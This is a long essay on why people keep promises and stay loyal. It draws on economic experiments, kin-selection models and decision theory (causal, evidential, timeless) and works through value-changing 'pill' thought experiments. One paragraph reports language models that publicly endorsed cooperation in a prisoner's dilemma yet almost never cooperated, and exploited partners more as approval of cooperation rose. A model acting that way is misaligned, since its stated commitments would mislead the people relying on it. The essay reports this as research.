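In experiments where a lie would benefit the liar and the listener equally, a significant proportion of people still tell the truth. Anyone who cared only about the two payoffs would lie, so concern for what the listener gets can't be the only reason for their honesty. They may treat lying as forbidden, or they may dislike it but be willing to lie for a large enough gain.

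Capraro and Perc also ask whether people follow their own standards or other people's. Arthur Schram and Gary Charness gave dictators third-party advice on how they ought to behave. The advice made dictators more generous only when others would see their choices. This suggests that some conformity is meant to impress observers, and that something else must explain why people are generous when nobody is watching.

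In *Exploit or conform?*, Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026) gave three language models one-shot social dilemmas and told them what percentage of a community thought cooperation was good. In a dilemma where it pays to cooperate only if the other player doesn't, the models generally cooperated less as that percentage rose, as though approval of cooperation meant they could safely exploit the other player. When the prompt said that the user also cared about conformity and self-consistency, they generally cooperated more as it rose. In the prisoner's dilemma, models that had to state a belief in public endorsed cooperation more as community support grew but almost never cooperated. Multiplying the payoffs by 1,000 had no clear effect. Because the researchers wrote the motives into the prompt, the study shows at most how these models respond when told which considerations to balance, not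 how people combine loyalty with gain.

### Why people keep promises

Promises test loyalty better than gifts of money do, because a person who breaks a promise lets somebody down. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg studied a game in which the first player could either end the game at once, leaving the players with $5 each, or trust the second player. A trusted second player could either take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and give the first a five-in-six chance of $12. A first player who got nothing couldn't tell whether the reason was selfishness or bad luck.

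The share of second players who chose the cooperative option rose from 44% without messages to 67% when they could first send a message to the other player. Charness and Dufwenberg explained this increase by guilt aversion, the idea that people dislike giving others less than they think those others expect.

In a simple version of the idea, the second player feels guilt worth g dollars for each dollar by which he disappoints the first. Cooperation is worth $10 on average to the first player, so if he thinks she puts its probability at t, he thinks she expects 10t dollars. Taking the $14 is then worth 14 − 10gt to him, while cooperating pays him $10, so he cooperates when g × t is at least 0.4. If g is 0.8, he cooperates when t is at least 50%. A promise that raises t from 40% to 70% therefore changes his choice, even though he places no value on keeping his word as such.

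Christoph Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) separated guilt aversion from a concern to keep one's own word. Pairs exchanged messages before learning which of them would make the decision. Vanberg then gave half the decision-makers a new partner and showed them the messages that partner had received from someone else. The partners didn't know about the switch, so those who had received a promise still expected the decision-maker to keep it.

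Guilt aversion predicts that decision-makers will treat a partner they made a promise to the same as a new partner who received a promise from someone else, if they think both have equally high expectations. About 73% of those who had made a promise cooperated with the partner who had received it. Only about 54% cooperated with a new partner, although they thought the new partner's expectations were about as high. People apparently care about keeping their own promises, not just about meeting others' expectations.

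Later evidence suggests that expectations matter too. In *Promises and Expectations* (2017), Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer varied how confident people could be that a partner would keep a promise to them. Partners were more likely to keep their promises when they thought the other person expected more.

Vanberg's result is what Perplexed's "honor module" would predict, since it makes people averse to breaking their own promises. It also fits Nozick's idea that a constraint applies to the agent's own conduct. But about a quarter of those who promised took the money when the difference was small, so either many people have no such constraint or it has exceptions. An aversion that differs from person to person explains this variation more easily.

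A decision-rule theorist can also explain the result. The original partners exchanged promises before they knew their roles, so either might have needed the other's help. If they reason alike, the decision-maker's choice is evidence of what his partner would have done in his place. He and the new partner exchanged no promises. The theorist would have to show that people keep more promises when they think their partners reason as they do, which Vanberg didn't test.

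### Values that people call absolute

Promises to strangers in a laboratory are perhaps too trivial to act as constraints, if a quarter of people will break one for a few dollars. In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied values that people said they would never trade for anything else, such as the preservation of natural forests. They found that people with a protected value tended to regard a small violation as just as bad as a large one. These people also cared whether they took part in the violation themselves, not only how much damage it caused.

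Both tendencies support the constraint view, since someone who only weighs damage should mind a large violation more than a small one and care less about who commits it. Baron and Spranca also found that people with protected values tend to deny that those values conflict with their other goals. This denial resembles the convenient thinking that Rabin describes, except that it spares people a hard choice instead of excusing a selfish one.

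In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Sarah Leshner tested whether people who called a value absolute meant it. People were more willing to compromise when the harm was unlikely and small. They also often withdrew the claim after trying to think of cases in which the benefits would be great enough to justify violating the value. Baron and Leshner concluded that many such claims are too sweeping because people make them without much reflection.

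Few of these people, then, hold an absolute ban on betrayal, which would make an accomplice refuse to say anything that carried even a tiny risk of betraying his partner. A finite weight explains why they accept small risks, but so does a constraint with a threshold. Real offers that vary both the risk and the reward could help distinguish these explanations. Questionnaire answers are weak evidence here, because people can claim that they would never sell out, or that they would be reasonable about it, without having to act on the claim.

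### How others judge people who put strangers first

Loyalty to relatives can also affect a person's reputation. McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, asked Americans to judge the characters in short stories. In one story, John helps a new neighbour move in. The neighbour is either a stranger or a cousin he hasn't seen or spoken to in years. In another version, both are moving in and he helps only one.

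In the first study, 209 people rated how good each character was from 1 to 7. When only one person needed help, characters scored 6.27 for helping a stranger and 6.07 for helping a relative. When both needed help, characters scored 4.91 for choosing the stranger and 5.35 for choosing the relative. Trustworthiness ratings for that choice differed slightly more, at 4.81 for the stranger and 5.37 for the relative. The penalty for choosing the stranger appeared in all four later studies when the story gave no reason to be impartial. The extra credit for helping a stranger when no one else needed help was less reliable, and it didn't appear in three of those studies taken individually.

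People also thought worse of characters who stayed at home playing video games if the person they ignored was a relative. But someone who helped a stranger instead of a cousin still scored above the midpoint in the first study, and later participants rated such people well above those who had ignored a cousin and helped no one. Participants seem to have treated duty to family as one consideration among several, since they should have disapproved outright of anyone who broke an absolute rule.

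The last study gave some characters jobs that require impartiality. In one story, a professor has time to help only one of two students, one of whom is her cousin's daughter. In these stories, participants thought better of people who helped the stranger. Someone who wants a good reputation therefore can't always favor relatives and has to know which loyalty others expect in each role. A weighing theorist can account for this by including the expected loss of trust in the utility function, and a constraint theorist can do so by saying that roles determine which duties apply.

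McManus, Mason and Young (2021), in *Re-examining the role of family relationships in structuring perceived helping obligations*, ran two further experiments with 1,310 people. The earlier studies had asked about obligations only after participants knew what the character did, so their opinion of the character might have influenced their answers. This time participants judged the obligation first, and they thought people owed more to siblings than to cousins, and more to cousins than to strangers. These judgements were more strongly associated with how close and helpful participants thought the relationship was than with how closely related they thought the two people were. The gradation fits the view that kinship is a consideration to weigh, though a theorist could also rank several constraints in the same order.

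None of these participants had to give anything up, and their opinions of John don't show how John decides. McManus and colleagues review studies that come closer to measuring choices. In one, people held an uncomfortable squat against a wall to earn money for a relative, and held it longer for a parent or sibling than for a grandparent or cousin. In others, people said they would be less likely to report a brother than a stranger for the same crime.

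Another result separates care for a relative from a constraint against harming one. Robert Kurzban, Peter DeScioli and Daniel Fein found that people were more willing to sacrifice one brother to save five brothers than to sacrifice one stranger to save five strangers. If loyalty to a brother were mainly a ban on harming him, people should have been less willing to sacrifice him. They answered as though their concern for all six brothers had weakened the ordinary ban on killing. The dilemmas were hypothetical, but the answers fit Rabin's suggestion that moral constraints might come from upbringing, whereas care for kin might be as innate as self-interest and act as a true preference. On his account, a parent would want to know whether something will hurt her child even when she would rather not know whether it will hurt a stranger. Rabin knew of no research on whether people deceive themselves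 less when their relatives are at risk.

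## What natural selection would build: care for kin as a value or as a way of choosing

If care for kin is innate, as Rabin suggested, people might have inherited a concern for their relatives' welfare, which would suit the weighing view. Or they might have inherited a way of choosing that leads to the same sacrifices for relatives without the concern. Biologists have a simple rule for when natural selection favors such sacrifices, and both kinds of agent can follow it.

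### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours a gene that makes an animal help its relatives at a cost to itself. In the form given by Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, the gene spreads when

rb − c > 0

Here c is what the helper loses in offspring, b is what its relative gains, and r is their relatedness. For full siblings r is 1/2, because a gene that one of them inherited from a parent has an even chance of being in the other. Suppose an animal loses two offspring by helping a brother. If the brother gains five, rb − c is 0.5 × 5 − 2, or 0.5, and the gene for helping spreads. If he gains only three, rb − c is −0.5, and the gene dies out. A first cousin, whose r is 1/8, would have to gain more than sixteen for the gene to spread.

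Hamilton also thought that evolved animals would behave as if they were trying to maximize their inclusive fitness, which adds their effects on relatives, weighted by relatedness, to their own reproduction. This claim about what individuals seem to want is separate from Hamilton's rule, which is about genes. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, examined the claim with a simple model in which organisms meet in pairs and each is born either a helper or a non-helper. They then imagined rational players facing the same payoffs and asked which utility function would lead them to the outcome that evolution reaches.

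### Two agents that obey the rule

Suppose two brothers can each help the other, and helping leaves the helper with 2 fewer offspring and his brother with 5 more. The table gives one brother's payoff in offspring.

| | Brother helps | Brother doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | 3 | −2 |
| **Don't help** | 5 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agent who wants only his own offspring, and who takes his brother's choice as given, will never help.

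Now suppose he adds half his brother's payoff to his own, like the altruists of the weighing view. If his brother helps, helping is worth 3 + 1.5, or 4.5, and not helping is worth 5 − 1, or 4. If his brother doesn't help, helping is worth −2 + 2.5, or 0.5, and not helping is worth 0. Helping is worth 0.5 more in both cases, which is rb − c.

A different agent cares only about his own offspring but treats his choice as evidence of his brother's. Relatedness measures the strength of that evidence, since biologists often define r as the chance that a helper's partner is a helper, minus the chance that a non-helper's partner is one. If 40% of the population helps and r is 1/2, those chances are 70% and 20%. Helping is then worth 0.7 × 5 − 2, or 1.5, to this agent, and not helping is worth 0.2 × 5, or 1, so helping is again ahead by 0.5.

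The altruist seems to count some gains twice, since his brother's payoff includes both the help the altruist gave and whatever the brother would have had anyway. Hamilton's original, stricter definition removed from an animal's fitness everything that others contributed, then added only the effects that the animal itself caused. Okasha and Martens show that in this simple case the stricter definition does not change the choice, because it subtracts the same amount from both options. *The Strategic Reference Gene* (2018) finds that the two definitions are certain to predict the same behaviour only when costs and benefits simply add up.

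### When helping together pays extra

The effects of helping often don't simply add together. Suppose a brother who helps loses 2 and the other gains only 3, but if both help, they can also drive off a predator, which is worth another 1.5 to each. If both help, each gains 2.5 overall.

The self-interested agent can evaluate a choice here with a formula that the biologist Alan Grafen proposed in 1979. The formula gives weight r to the payoff the agent would get if his brother did the same as he does, and weight 1 − r to the payoff he would get from what his brother does otherwise. The table compares this evaluation with the altruist's.

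| | Brother helps | Brother doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruist: help** | 3.75 | −0.5 |
| **Altruist: don't help** | 2 | 0 |
| **Grafen's formula: help** | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| **Grafen's formula: don't help** | 1.5 | 0 |

The altruist helps his brother if his brother helps too, but not otherwise. Two altruists who expect no help from each other will therefore never start helping. An agent who uses Grafen's formula helps whether or not his brother does.

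In Okasha and Martens's model, whether helping spreads depends on the sign of

rb − c + d × [r + p(1 − r)]

where d is the bonus and p is the share of helpers. With these numbers it rises from 0.25 when helpers are very rare to 1 when nearly everyone helps. It is always positive, so helping takes over the whole population. The expression is also what a self-interested evidential agent would expect to gain by helping in a population with that share of helpers. So evolution ends where the agent with Grafen's formula would, and the altruists might not get there.

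In the accomplices' table, a man who stays silent while his partner betrays him ends up 1 worse off than under mutual betrayal, and his partner ends up 4 better off. If those effects simply added, mutual silence would leave each man 3 better off, but it leaves him only 2 better off, so the bonus d is −1. Suppose the accomplices are brothers and the numbers are offspring. As before, an altruist who gives his brother a weight of 1/2 would betray a silent brother but stay silent for one who betrayed him. If two such brothers both randomize, they settle on staying silent two thirds of the time. Under selection, silence would keep spreading until nobody betrayed anyone.

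Okasha and Martens conclude that animals need not behave as if they were maximizing inclusive fitness, even at evolutionary equilibrium. In their model, animals behave instead as if they were maximizing Grafen's quantity. The model assumes that organisms reproduce asexually, meet one partner each and have a constant relatedness. Okasha and Martens leave open whether the result extends to more realistic populations.

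### Which decision theory selection resembles

The philosopher Brian Skyrms had already argued in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994) that Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the standard statement of evidential decision theory, provides the right framework for evolution when individuals tend to interact with others of their own type.

Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*, compares how biologists average a strategy's payoffs with how decision theorists average an act's utilities. If animals meet at random, every strategy faces the same mix of partners. A biologist averages its payoffs over that mix, much as the statistician Leonard Savage averaged utilities over states of the world that don't depend on the act. If helpers tend to meet helpers, each strategy faces a different mix, so the biologist has to use the probability of each kind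 of partner given the strategy, as Jeffrey used the probability of each state given the act. A strategy can then spread even though its rival would do better with any given partner.

Skyrms also shows that the altruist's sum can go badly wrong. Suppose clones meet only each other. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each, while a defector who met a cooperator would get 7 and leave the cooperator with 1. Cooperation wins because the two types never meet. But clones have a relatedness of 1, so the sum is 7 + 1 = 8 for a defector facing a cooperator and only 3 + 3 = 6 for a cooperator facing a cooperator. It therefore predicts a mixed population. Hamilton used this sum in a 1971 paper, though Skyrms thinks that Hamilton's 1964 theory, read carefully, avoids the mistake.

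Martens (2019), in *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory*, draws the opposite comparison. Biologists can credit an animal with the effects of its act on itself and its relatives, or count only the animal's own offspring, including those it owes to its relatives' help. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, and most biologists think they describe the same causal process. Martens argues that the second method is ambiguous about what causes what. He likens the first to causal decision theory and thinks only it separates the causes clearly.

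In the original example, one brother's help causes the other to have five more offspring, and a causal theorist can count those offspring if the helper values them. His help doesn't cause his brother to help him, but it tends to go with having a helpful brother, which matters to an evidential theorist who values only his own offspring. So selection can resemble either theory, depending on which utility function one pairs with it. Martens's division is clearest when payoffs are additive, which is also when both methods lead to the same simple advice. Okasha and Martens point out that when helping together brings a bonus, it is hard to say how much of it each brother caused.

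Neither comparison favours functional decision theory, which descends from the rule SilasBarta had in mind. Skyrms quotes Hamilton's remark that it makes no difference why altruists end up with altruists, whether they are relatives, recognize each other, or have a gene for altruism that also affects where they like to live. Functional decision theory ignores such correlations unless they come from the agents' reasoning. It would count the correlation between two brothers if a gene gave them the same reasoning, but not if the gene simply made them both generous.

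### Preferences that resist invasion

So far the organisms have inherited their acts. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, in work published from 2013 onwards, let people inherit preferences and choose rationally according to them. The number of descendants depends on material payoffs, whatever a person prefers. Alger and Weibull asked which preferences would survive when a few people with different ones appeared. Their answer was

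U(x, y) = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

Here x is a person's own strategy, y is the other person's, and π(x, y) is the material payoff from playing x against y. The last term is what the person would get if the other person also played x. He is selfish when κ is 0 and Roemer's Kantian optimizer when κ is 1. The value of κ that survives natural selection equals the degree to which people of the same type tend to meet each other. For siblings, this is their relatedness, and the formula becomes Grafen's.

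Suppose almost everyone plays y and a few newcomers play x. Because of the sorting, a newcomer meets another newcomer a share κ of the time and otherwise meets a resident, so his average payoff is U(x, y). If the residents have these preferences and y is their best choice against y, no other x can earn the newcomers more than y would.

The result assumes that people can't see one another's preferences and don't meet at random, as Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025) explain in a review of this literature in *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*. If people met at random and couldn't see one another's preferences, only behaviour that maximizes one's own payoff would survive. If they could see one another's preferences, other motives could survive even when they met at random. This last case is close to Gauthier's argument that constrained maximizers gain only if others can see their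 disposition.

Avataneo and colleagues also report two criticisms. Jonathan Newton showed that the result fails if the degree of sorting can evolve. Aslıhan Akdeniz, Christopher Graser and Matthijs van Veelen found a problem in the original result and showed that altruism does at least as well as this Kantian preference if mixed equilibria are allowed.

The preference differs from altruism in what it adds to a person's own payoff. In *How norms shape the evolution of prosocial behavior*, Mintz and Fu (2024) write compassion as adding the other person's payoff, π(y, x), and what they call universalizability as adding π(x, x). They note that universalizability can forbid littering, which may harm nobody in particular until everyone does it.

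In the accomplices' table, someone with Alger and Weibull's preferences values silence towards a silent partner at 3 and betrayal at 5 − 4κ, so he stays silent if κ is above 1/2. An altruist would do so only if he gave his partner a weight above 2/3. If both weights are 0.6, the first man stays silent and the altruist betrays his partner. In the footballers' case, a player who expects his teammate to go left will go right only if κ is above 10/11, which is much higher than siblings' relatedness.

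The formula contains no concern for anyone else, but it does not clearly support the decision-rule view, because Alger and Weibull put the last term in the utility function. A man with κ at 0.6 stays loyal to the simple friend, who would keep silent whatever anyone else did, because the man prefers to act as he would want both of them to act. If κ were instead his estimate of the chance that his friend would copy him, it would fall to zero once he knew his friend well, and he would take the 5. The same formula can describe a value or a belief, but only the belief changes as the agent learns more about his partner.

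### Five moral foundations as changes to payoffs

In Alger and Weibull's model, people differ only in how moral they are, and in a stable population everyone is equally moral. Avataneo and colleagues wanted to explain why people have several kinds of moral motive. They started from moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, which traces moral judgements to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

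In their model, people meet at random and see one another's preferences. Each pair plays a game with two acts. Each person's preferences add a bonus to his payoff for one act, and the bonus may depend on what the other person does. The table applies their definitions to the accomplices.

| Foundation | What earns the bonus | If the partner is silent | If the partner betrays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | The best result for the other person | Silence | Silence |
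| Fairness | The most equal payoffs | Silence | Betrayal |
| Loyalty | Helping someone who does his part, harming someone who doesn't | Silence | Betrayal |
| Authority | The greatest advantage over the other person | Betrayal | Betrayal |
| Sanctity | Doing one's own part, whatever the other does | Silence | Silence |

"His part" is the act that would give the highest total payoff if both people did it. Loyalty and fairness coincide here, as do care and sanctity, but Avataneo and colleagues prove that any two of the five differ in some game. Loyalty in their model lapses if the other person behaves badly. They concede that it would often be more natural to define loyalty as favouring one's own group, but their simple games have no groups. So being someone's brother isn't enough to earn his loyalty in this model.

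A motive counts as stable here if the people who have it do at least as well, on average, as a small number of newcomers with any other motive. Each of the five motives is stable in some games, and every game has at least two stable motives, so people with different morals can coexist. Someone designing a moral code to raise everyone's payoffs as far as stability allows would need only fairness or loyalty.

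Avataneo and colleagues also studied what they call moral overdrive, in which the bonus is so large that a person ignores the payoffs. An accomplice with an absolute rule against betrayal would be in overdrive. Overdrive can be stable, but never in a game where it makes people better off than they would be without the moral motive.

The accomplices' table suggests why. Suppose loyal men get a bonus of 10 for keeping silent with a silent partner and 10 for betraying a traitor. If a partner keeps silent 60% of the time, silence is worth 0.6 × 13, or 7.8, to a loyal man. Betrayal is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 11, or 7.4, so he keeps silent. A newcomer who doesn't care what he does can therefore keep silent 60% of the time and average 3.8, while loyal men get 3 from one another before bonuses. If the bonus for mutual silence were only 2, a loyal man would betray any partner who might betray him, and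 the newcomer would gain nothing. So in this model loyal men can be exploited when their loyalty is stronger than it needs to be to keep them silent with one another.

The theory also predicts that more market-oriented societies will have more sanctity and less care, in the model's sense of those words. Avataneo and colleagues found support for this in the World Values Survey, but differences between countries have many causes.

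Mintz and Fu reached a different conclusion about which motives help. In their simulations, compassion and universalizability led to cooperation in a wide range of prisoner's dilemmas, but reciprocity and equity did not do so on their own. Their players meet at random and can observe how others behave, but not how much others care about a norm. Because assumptions like these strongly affect the results, none of these models can show which motives human ancestors evolved.

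### The exchange over parental care

SilasBarta had proposed a much simpler evolutionary argument in 2010. He compared natural selection to the hitchhiker's driver, because it removes lines of animals that don't care for their young. He explained a devoted parent the same way he had explained the survivor who pays Omega. A selfish parent could still make sacrifices if it used one of the decision rules that could have survived natural selection. He thought this explanation was simpler than adding the child's welfare to the parent's utility function, since any explanation has to assume natural selection.

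Perplexed said that he missed the comparison at first because Darwinians took parental care for granted. To a Darwinian, he wrote, a rabbit runs from a fox only so that it can have more young later. Hamilton's new idea was that animals also evolve to help siblings, cousins and nephews, which made care for offspring one case of a more general theory. Perplexed suggested that one could fit ideas about Omega into ordinary utility theory in a similar way, with a quantity called "inclusive utility", which he didn't define. If it meant one's own payoff plus a relative's payoff times r, it would have the same problem that Okasha and Martens found with bonuses for helping together.

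The rabbit example supports Perplexed's side more strongly than he argued. SilasBarta took the parent's self-interest as given and counted concern for the child as an extra assumption. But natural selection explains why animals protect themselves just as it explains why they protect their young, so a theory that includes both values adds nothing that evolution doesn't already account for.

Another participant in the exchange pointed to adults who don't want children but look after the ones they have, and took this as evidence against a basic concern for children. Perplexed answered this well by pointing out that a utility function ranks states of the world, and the birth of a child changes the world without changing the ranking. A person can therefore care about any child they have without wanting to have one.

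The comparison with the driver has a deeper problem, because she responds to what this particular traveller will do, whereas a parent's existence depends on what earlier generations did. A mother born with a mutation that makes her neglect her young has already had the benefit of her ancestors' care, and conversely, some parents look after their children although nobody looked after them. Hamilton's rule, by contrast, counts a future benefit that the care causes, so it covers even the first animal that ever cared for its young. Each of its offspring had an even chance of inheriting the gene, so the gene spread if the care saved more than twice as many offspring as the parent lost the chance to have by giving it.

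SilasBarta would have had a stronger case with siblings than with a parent and baby. When two brothers can help each other, a brother who helps does better partly because the other is likely to be a helper too, even though his own help doesn't cause the other to be one. A parent's care for a baby involves no such exchange.

### From origins to reasons

Even with siblings, the evolutionary argument doesn't show what goes on in the helper's mind. Natural selection acts on what animals do, so two mechanisms that always lead to the same acts spread equally well. Okasha and Martens note that in the additive case several utility functions fit the same evolutionary outcome. The participant who mentioned unwanted children also observed that his tongue detects sweetness, not healthfulness, although people evolved a sweet tooth because sugary food was good for their ancestors. Similarly, a parent may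 respond to a baby's smile without estimating how closely they are related.

Telling the mechanisms apart requires looking at what people do when they know more than the model allows. Suppose a selfish sister helps her brother only because her choice is evidence of his. If she notices that she has a strong urge to help, she can already infer that he probably has it too. She would learn nothing more about him by acting on it, so she has no reason left to help him. A sister who cares about her brother would help him anyway. Adoptive parents are a harder case for the decision-rule view, because they make sacrifices for a child they know doesn't share their genes. McManus and colleagues also found that people's judgements about what they owe their families follow how close the relationship is more than how closely related they are. All this suggests that people mostly inherited a tendency to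 become attached to those they live with, which a utility function can represent easily.

The evolutionary origin of such an attachment doesn't settle whether it is rational to act on it. A disposition spreads because people who have it leave more descendants, but many people want few descendants or none. If a traveller's ancestors survived by paying their debts, that may explain why he feels he ought to pay, but it gives him no selfish reason to do so once he is in town. The feeling's origin doesn't discredit it either. If a parent's love were irrational because it evolved, the traveller's wish to get out of the desert alive would be irrational too.

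Which disposition selection favours can depend on how common helping already is. If the helpers in the predator example are half-siblings, with a relatedness of 1/4, and the payoffs stay the same, then by Okasha and Martens's formula helping spreads only if more than about 78% of the population already helps. Otherwise it dies out. Two populations with the same payoffs could therefore end up with opposite habits because they started with different proportions of helpers. It would be strange to call sacrifice for a half-brother rational in one and irrational in the other for that reason alone.

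## Which procedures would an agent keep on reflection?

People can ask whether they would keep the dispositions they inherited. Suppose someone offers an agent a free and painless change to its values, constraints or decision rule, and the agent judges the offer by the procedure it already has. If it accepts, that procedure is not reflectively consistent. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, applies this test both to an artificial intelligence that can rewrite its own code and to a person comparing philosophies of decision.

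### Before the desert trip

A selfish traveller who follows causal decision theory learns, the night before he leaves, that his car will break down and that the only driver on the road will read his face to judge whether he would pay her for a rescue. He can take a pill that will make him pay. Taking it would cause the driver to see an honest face, so causal decision theory recommends the pill at any price below $979,010, which is the difference between what non-payers and payers lose on average with Yudkowsky and Soares's figures. The traveller therefore fails the test of whether he would keep his decision procedure on reflection.

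But he would not make himself someone who always pays. Suppose either of two drivers might find him. Anna will judge him tomorrow by his face, while Beth judged him last week from his old letters and has already decided whether she would stop. A pill he takes tonight can change what Anna sees but not what Beth has decided. By causal reasoning, being disposed to pay Anna gets him a ride, but being disposed to pay Beth only costs him $1,000. He will therefore choose a pill that makes him pay Anna but not Beth, and if Beth understood him well enough to foresee this, she has decided not to stop.

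Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an online reference entry, names this kind of successor after its parent, causal decision theory (CDT). In Newcomb's problem, the successor takes only the closed box if the predictor examined the successor, but takes both boxes if the predictor examined only its parent. The entry says the moment of the successor's creation has "magical significance" for it. That moment matters because the parent considered only what its rewriting would cause, and rewriting can't cause an earlier prediction.

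The change does little for two accomplices who think alike. If each man rewrites his rule alone in his cell, neither affects the other, so each will still betray his partner and get 1. If they could show each other their new rules before choosing, each might adopt a rule of staying silent with a partner who has the same rule, because showing it could cause his partner to stay silent. So the successor is loyal in much the same conditions as Gauthier's constrained maximizer, namely when other people can see what he is like.

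Evidential decision theory fails the test in a different case, which Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda. Researchers give each volunteer one of two sodas at random. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, the other for vanilla. Volunteers who drank the chocolate-inducing soda will receive $1,000,000, and those who eat vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of the people who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda. When an evidential reasoner chooses an ice cream after drinking her soda, she expects $900,000 from chocolate and $101,000 from vanilla, so she chooses chocolate. But before she is given a soda, committing herself to a flavour would give her no evidence about which soda she will get. She would then expect $501,000 from vanilla and $500,000 from chocolate, so she would bind herself to vanilla if she could.

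### The guilt pill

An agent that already values loyalty has less reason to want a change, but it matters what exactly the agent values. Gil and Frank are accomplices in separate cases, and each has a partner who is certain to stay silent. Betrayal would be worth 5 to each man, but both subtract 3 for disloyalty, which leaves 2. Silence is worth 3, so both stay silent. Gil subtracts the 3 because of the guilt he would feel. Frank subtracts it because he promised his partner that he wouldn't talk, and he wants that promise kept regardless of how breaking it would feel.

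A doctor offers each man a free pill that permanently removes his guilt and any other scruple about betrayal. Both men know they would talk if they took it. The table shows the value of each option by the man's present standards.

| | Refuse the pill and stay silent | Take the pill and betray |
|---|---|---|
| **Gil, who dreads guilt** | 3 | 5 |
| **Frank, who wants his promise kept** | 3 | 2 |

Gil accepts the pill and would give as much as 2 units for it. Frank refuses it because he would still have broken his promise, even if he no longer minded. He would give as much as 1 unit to stop someone from slipping the pill into his coffee.

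Before the offer, the same utility function described both men's choices. Perplexed's "honor module" could work in either way. The traveller will want to switch it off when he reaches town if it makes breaking promises unpleasant, but not if it makes him want the driver to get what he promised her. Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment leads to a similar test. A father who sits up with his sick son out of sympathy would gladly take something that let him sleep soundly, but one who does so out of commitment would refuse it.

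Gil's guilt may still be useful to him for a while. Suppose his partner can read faces and will stay silent only with someone who would feel guilty about talking. Gil then wants to keep his guilt until his partner has committed himself, and take the pill afterwards. But guilt that Gil can easily remove gives other people little assurance. A partner who knows about the pill will expect him to take it and will therefore talk, leaving Gil with 1.

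Frank would still give up his loyalty for a large enough payment. He would take the pill if the doctor paid him more than 1 unit, and he would talk to the police without the pill if the extra reward were more than 1 unit. Because he applies the same standard to both offers, nobody can use the pill to get him to talk for less.

An agent with a value like Frank's may still want to change its values. Suppose a traveller counts breaking a promise as no worse than losing $800. The driver charges $1,000, sees that he won't pay, and leaves him. Before the trip, the traveller would take a pill that made promises matter more to him, because by his present values, being alive and $1,000 poorer is much better than dying in the desert. Someone who wants to keep his promises won't want to lose that value, but he will want to strengthen it if it is too weak for the situations he expects.

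### Removing a ban

An agent can have reason to take a pill that removes an absolute constraint, even though no gain can outweigh the constraint. Suppose an accomplice has a constraint against betrayal and a partner who is certain to stay silent, and the doctor offers him a pill that removes the constraint. Taking the pill betrays nobody, so the constraint allows it. If he refuses the pill, he will stay silent and get 3. If he takes it, he will talk tomorrow and get 5, so he takes it. Nozick's constraints would also allow this choice, because they govern what a person does now and don't require anyone to minimise violations over time.

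The accomplice could reply that taking a pill in order to inform is already part of informing, much as hiring someone else to inform would be. On this reasonable reading, the ban forbids him from taking the pill to get the reward, but not from taking a headache cure that he knows will also remove his scruples, or a job that will gradually weaken them.

He could extend the ban to anything that would make him more likely to betray his partner. That rules out the pill, but also much else, since a new city, a new friend or a quarrel with his partner could each weaken his resolve a little. So he needs a threshold for how much weakening to allow, which brings back the problem of small risks adding up.

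A rule against deleting the ban on betrayal must also forbid deleting itself. Otherwise, he could take a pill on Monday that deletes the rule and another on Tuesday that deletes the ban. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski makes a general version of this point about agents that endorse the successors they create. Any property the argument for endorsement relies on must carry over to the successor, or the argument fails.

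A rule can forbid every change to itself, but the accomplice must then keep it even if he decides that he worded it badly or learns that his partner has hidden a bomb. His refusal of the pill is also weak evidence that the ban is worth keeping, because he rules out the pill before comparing it with anything. Raz's exclusionary reasons suggest a milder rule. If a promise to stay silent excludes the accomplice's own gain as a reason for talking, it could also exclude that gain as a reason for changing himself. He could then revise a bad rule to save lives, but he couldn't take the pill for the reward.

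Alternatively, he could value having the constraint, say at k. The pill would gain him 2, so he refuses it if k is above 2. But if the police raise the reward for betraying a silent partner to 500, the pill would gain him 497, and he takes it unless k is above 497. So even if no payoff can outweigh the constraint while he has it, he will take the pill whenever it gains him more than the finite value he places on having the constraint. If he values the constraint only because it earns people's trust, k falls to zero in his last job.

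He could make k so large that no realistic offer would match it, but then the test would be too easy to pass. Yudkowsky imagines a causal reasoner who values clear thinking above any sum of money, and who would therefore never rewrite himself to take only the closed box. Yudkowsky grants that this reasoner is reflectively consistent, but "only trivially so". Anyone who values a procedure enough will want to keep it, whether or not it is good.

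### The claim for timeless decision theory

According to the abstract of *Timeless Decision Theory*, causal and evidential decision-makers would choose to imitate a timeless decision-maker "on a large class of problems". A timeless decision-maker already pays the driver, so he would not need a pill that made him pay.

Yudkowsky limits the claim to a class of problems because some situations would make any sensible agent want to change its decision rule. In one of his examples, a superintelligence shows a parent box A, which holds $1,000, and box B, which holds $2,000. It can monitor thoughts and will kill the parent's three-year-old daughter unless the parent chooses by alphabetical order without considering the consequences. A parent who could rewrite their decision rule should do so at once. Yudkowsky doesn't think this counts against considering consequences, because the superintelligence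 rewards the way the parent decides rather than the choice itself.

He therefore considers "decision-determined" problems, in which the result depends only on what the agent decides, or would decide at some point in the problem, and not on how the agent reaches the decision. There, a new rule can help only by changing a decision. A timeless agent has already compared the possible decisions by their results, including their effect on what a predictor would have foreseen, so no new rule could do better as long as the agent has correctly worked out what depends on his decision. The timeless agent pays Beth as well as Anna if Beth used the letters to work through his reasoning, even though she did so last week. A causal agent who could rewrite himself would become one who pays Anna but not Beth.

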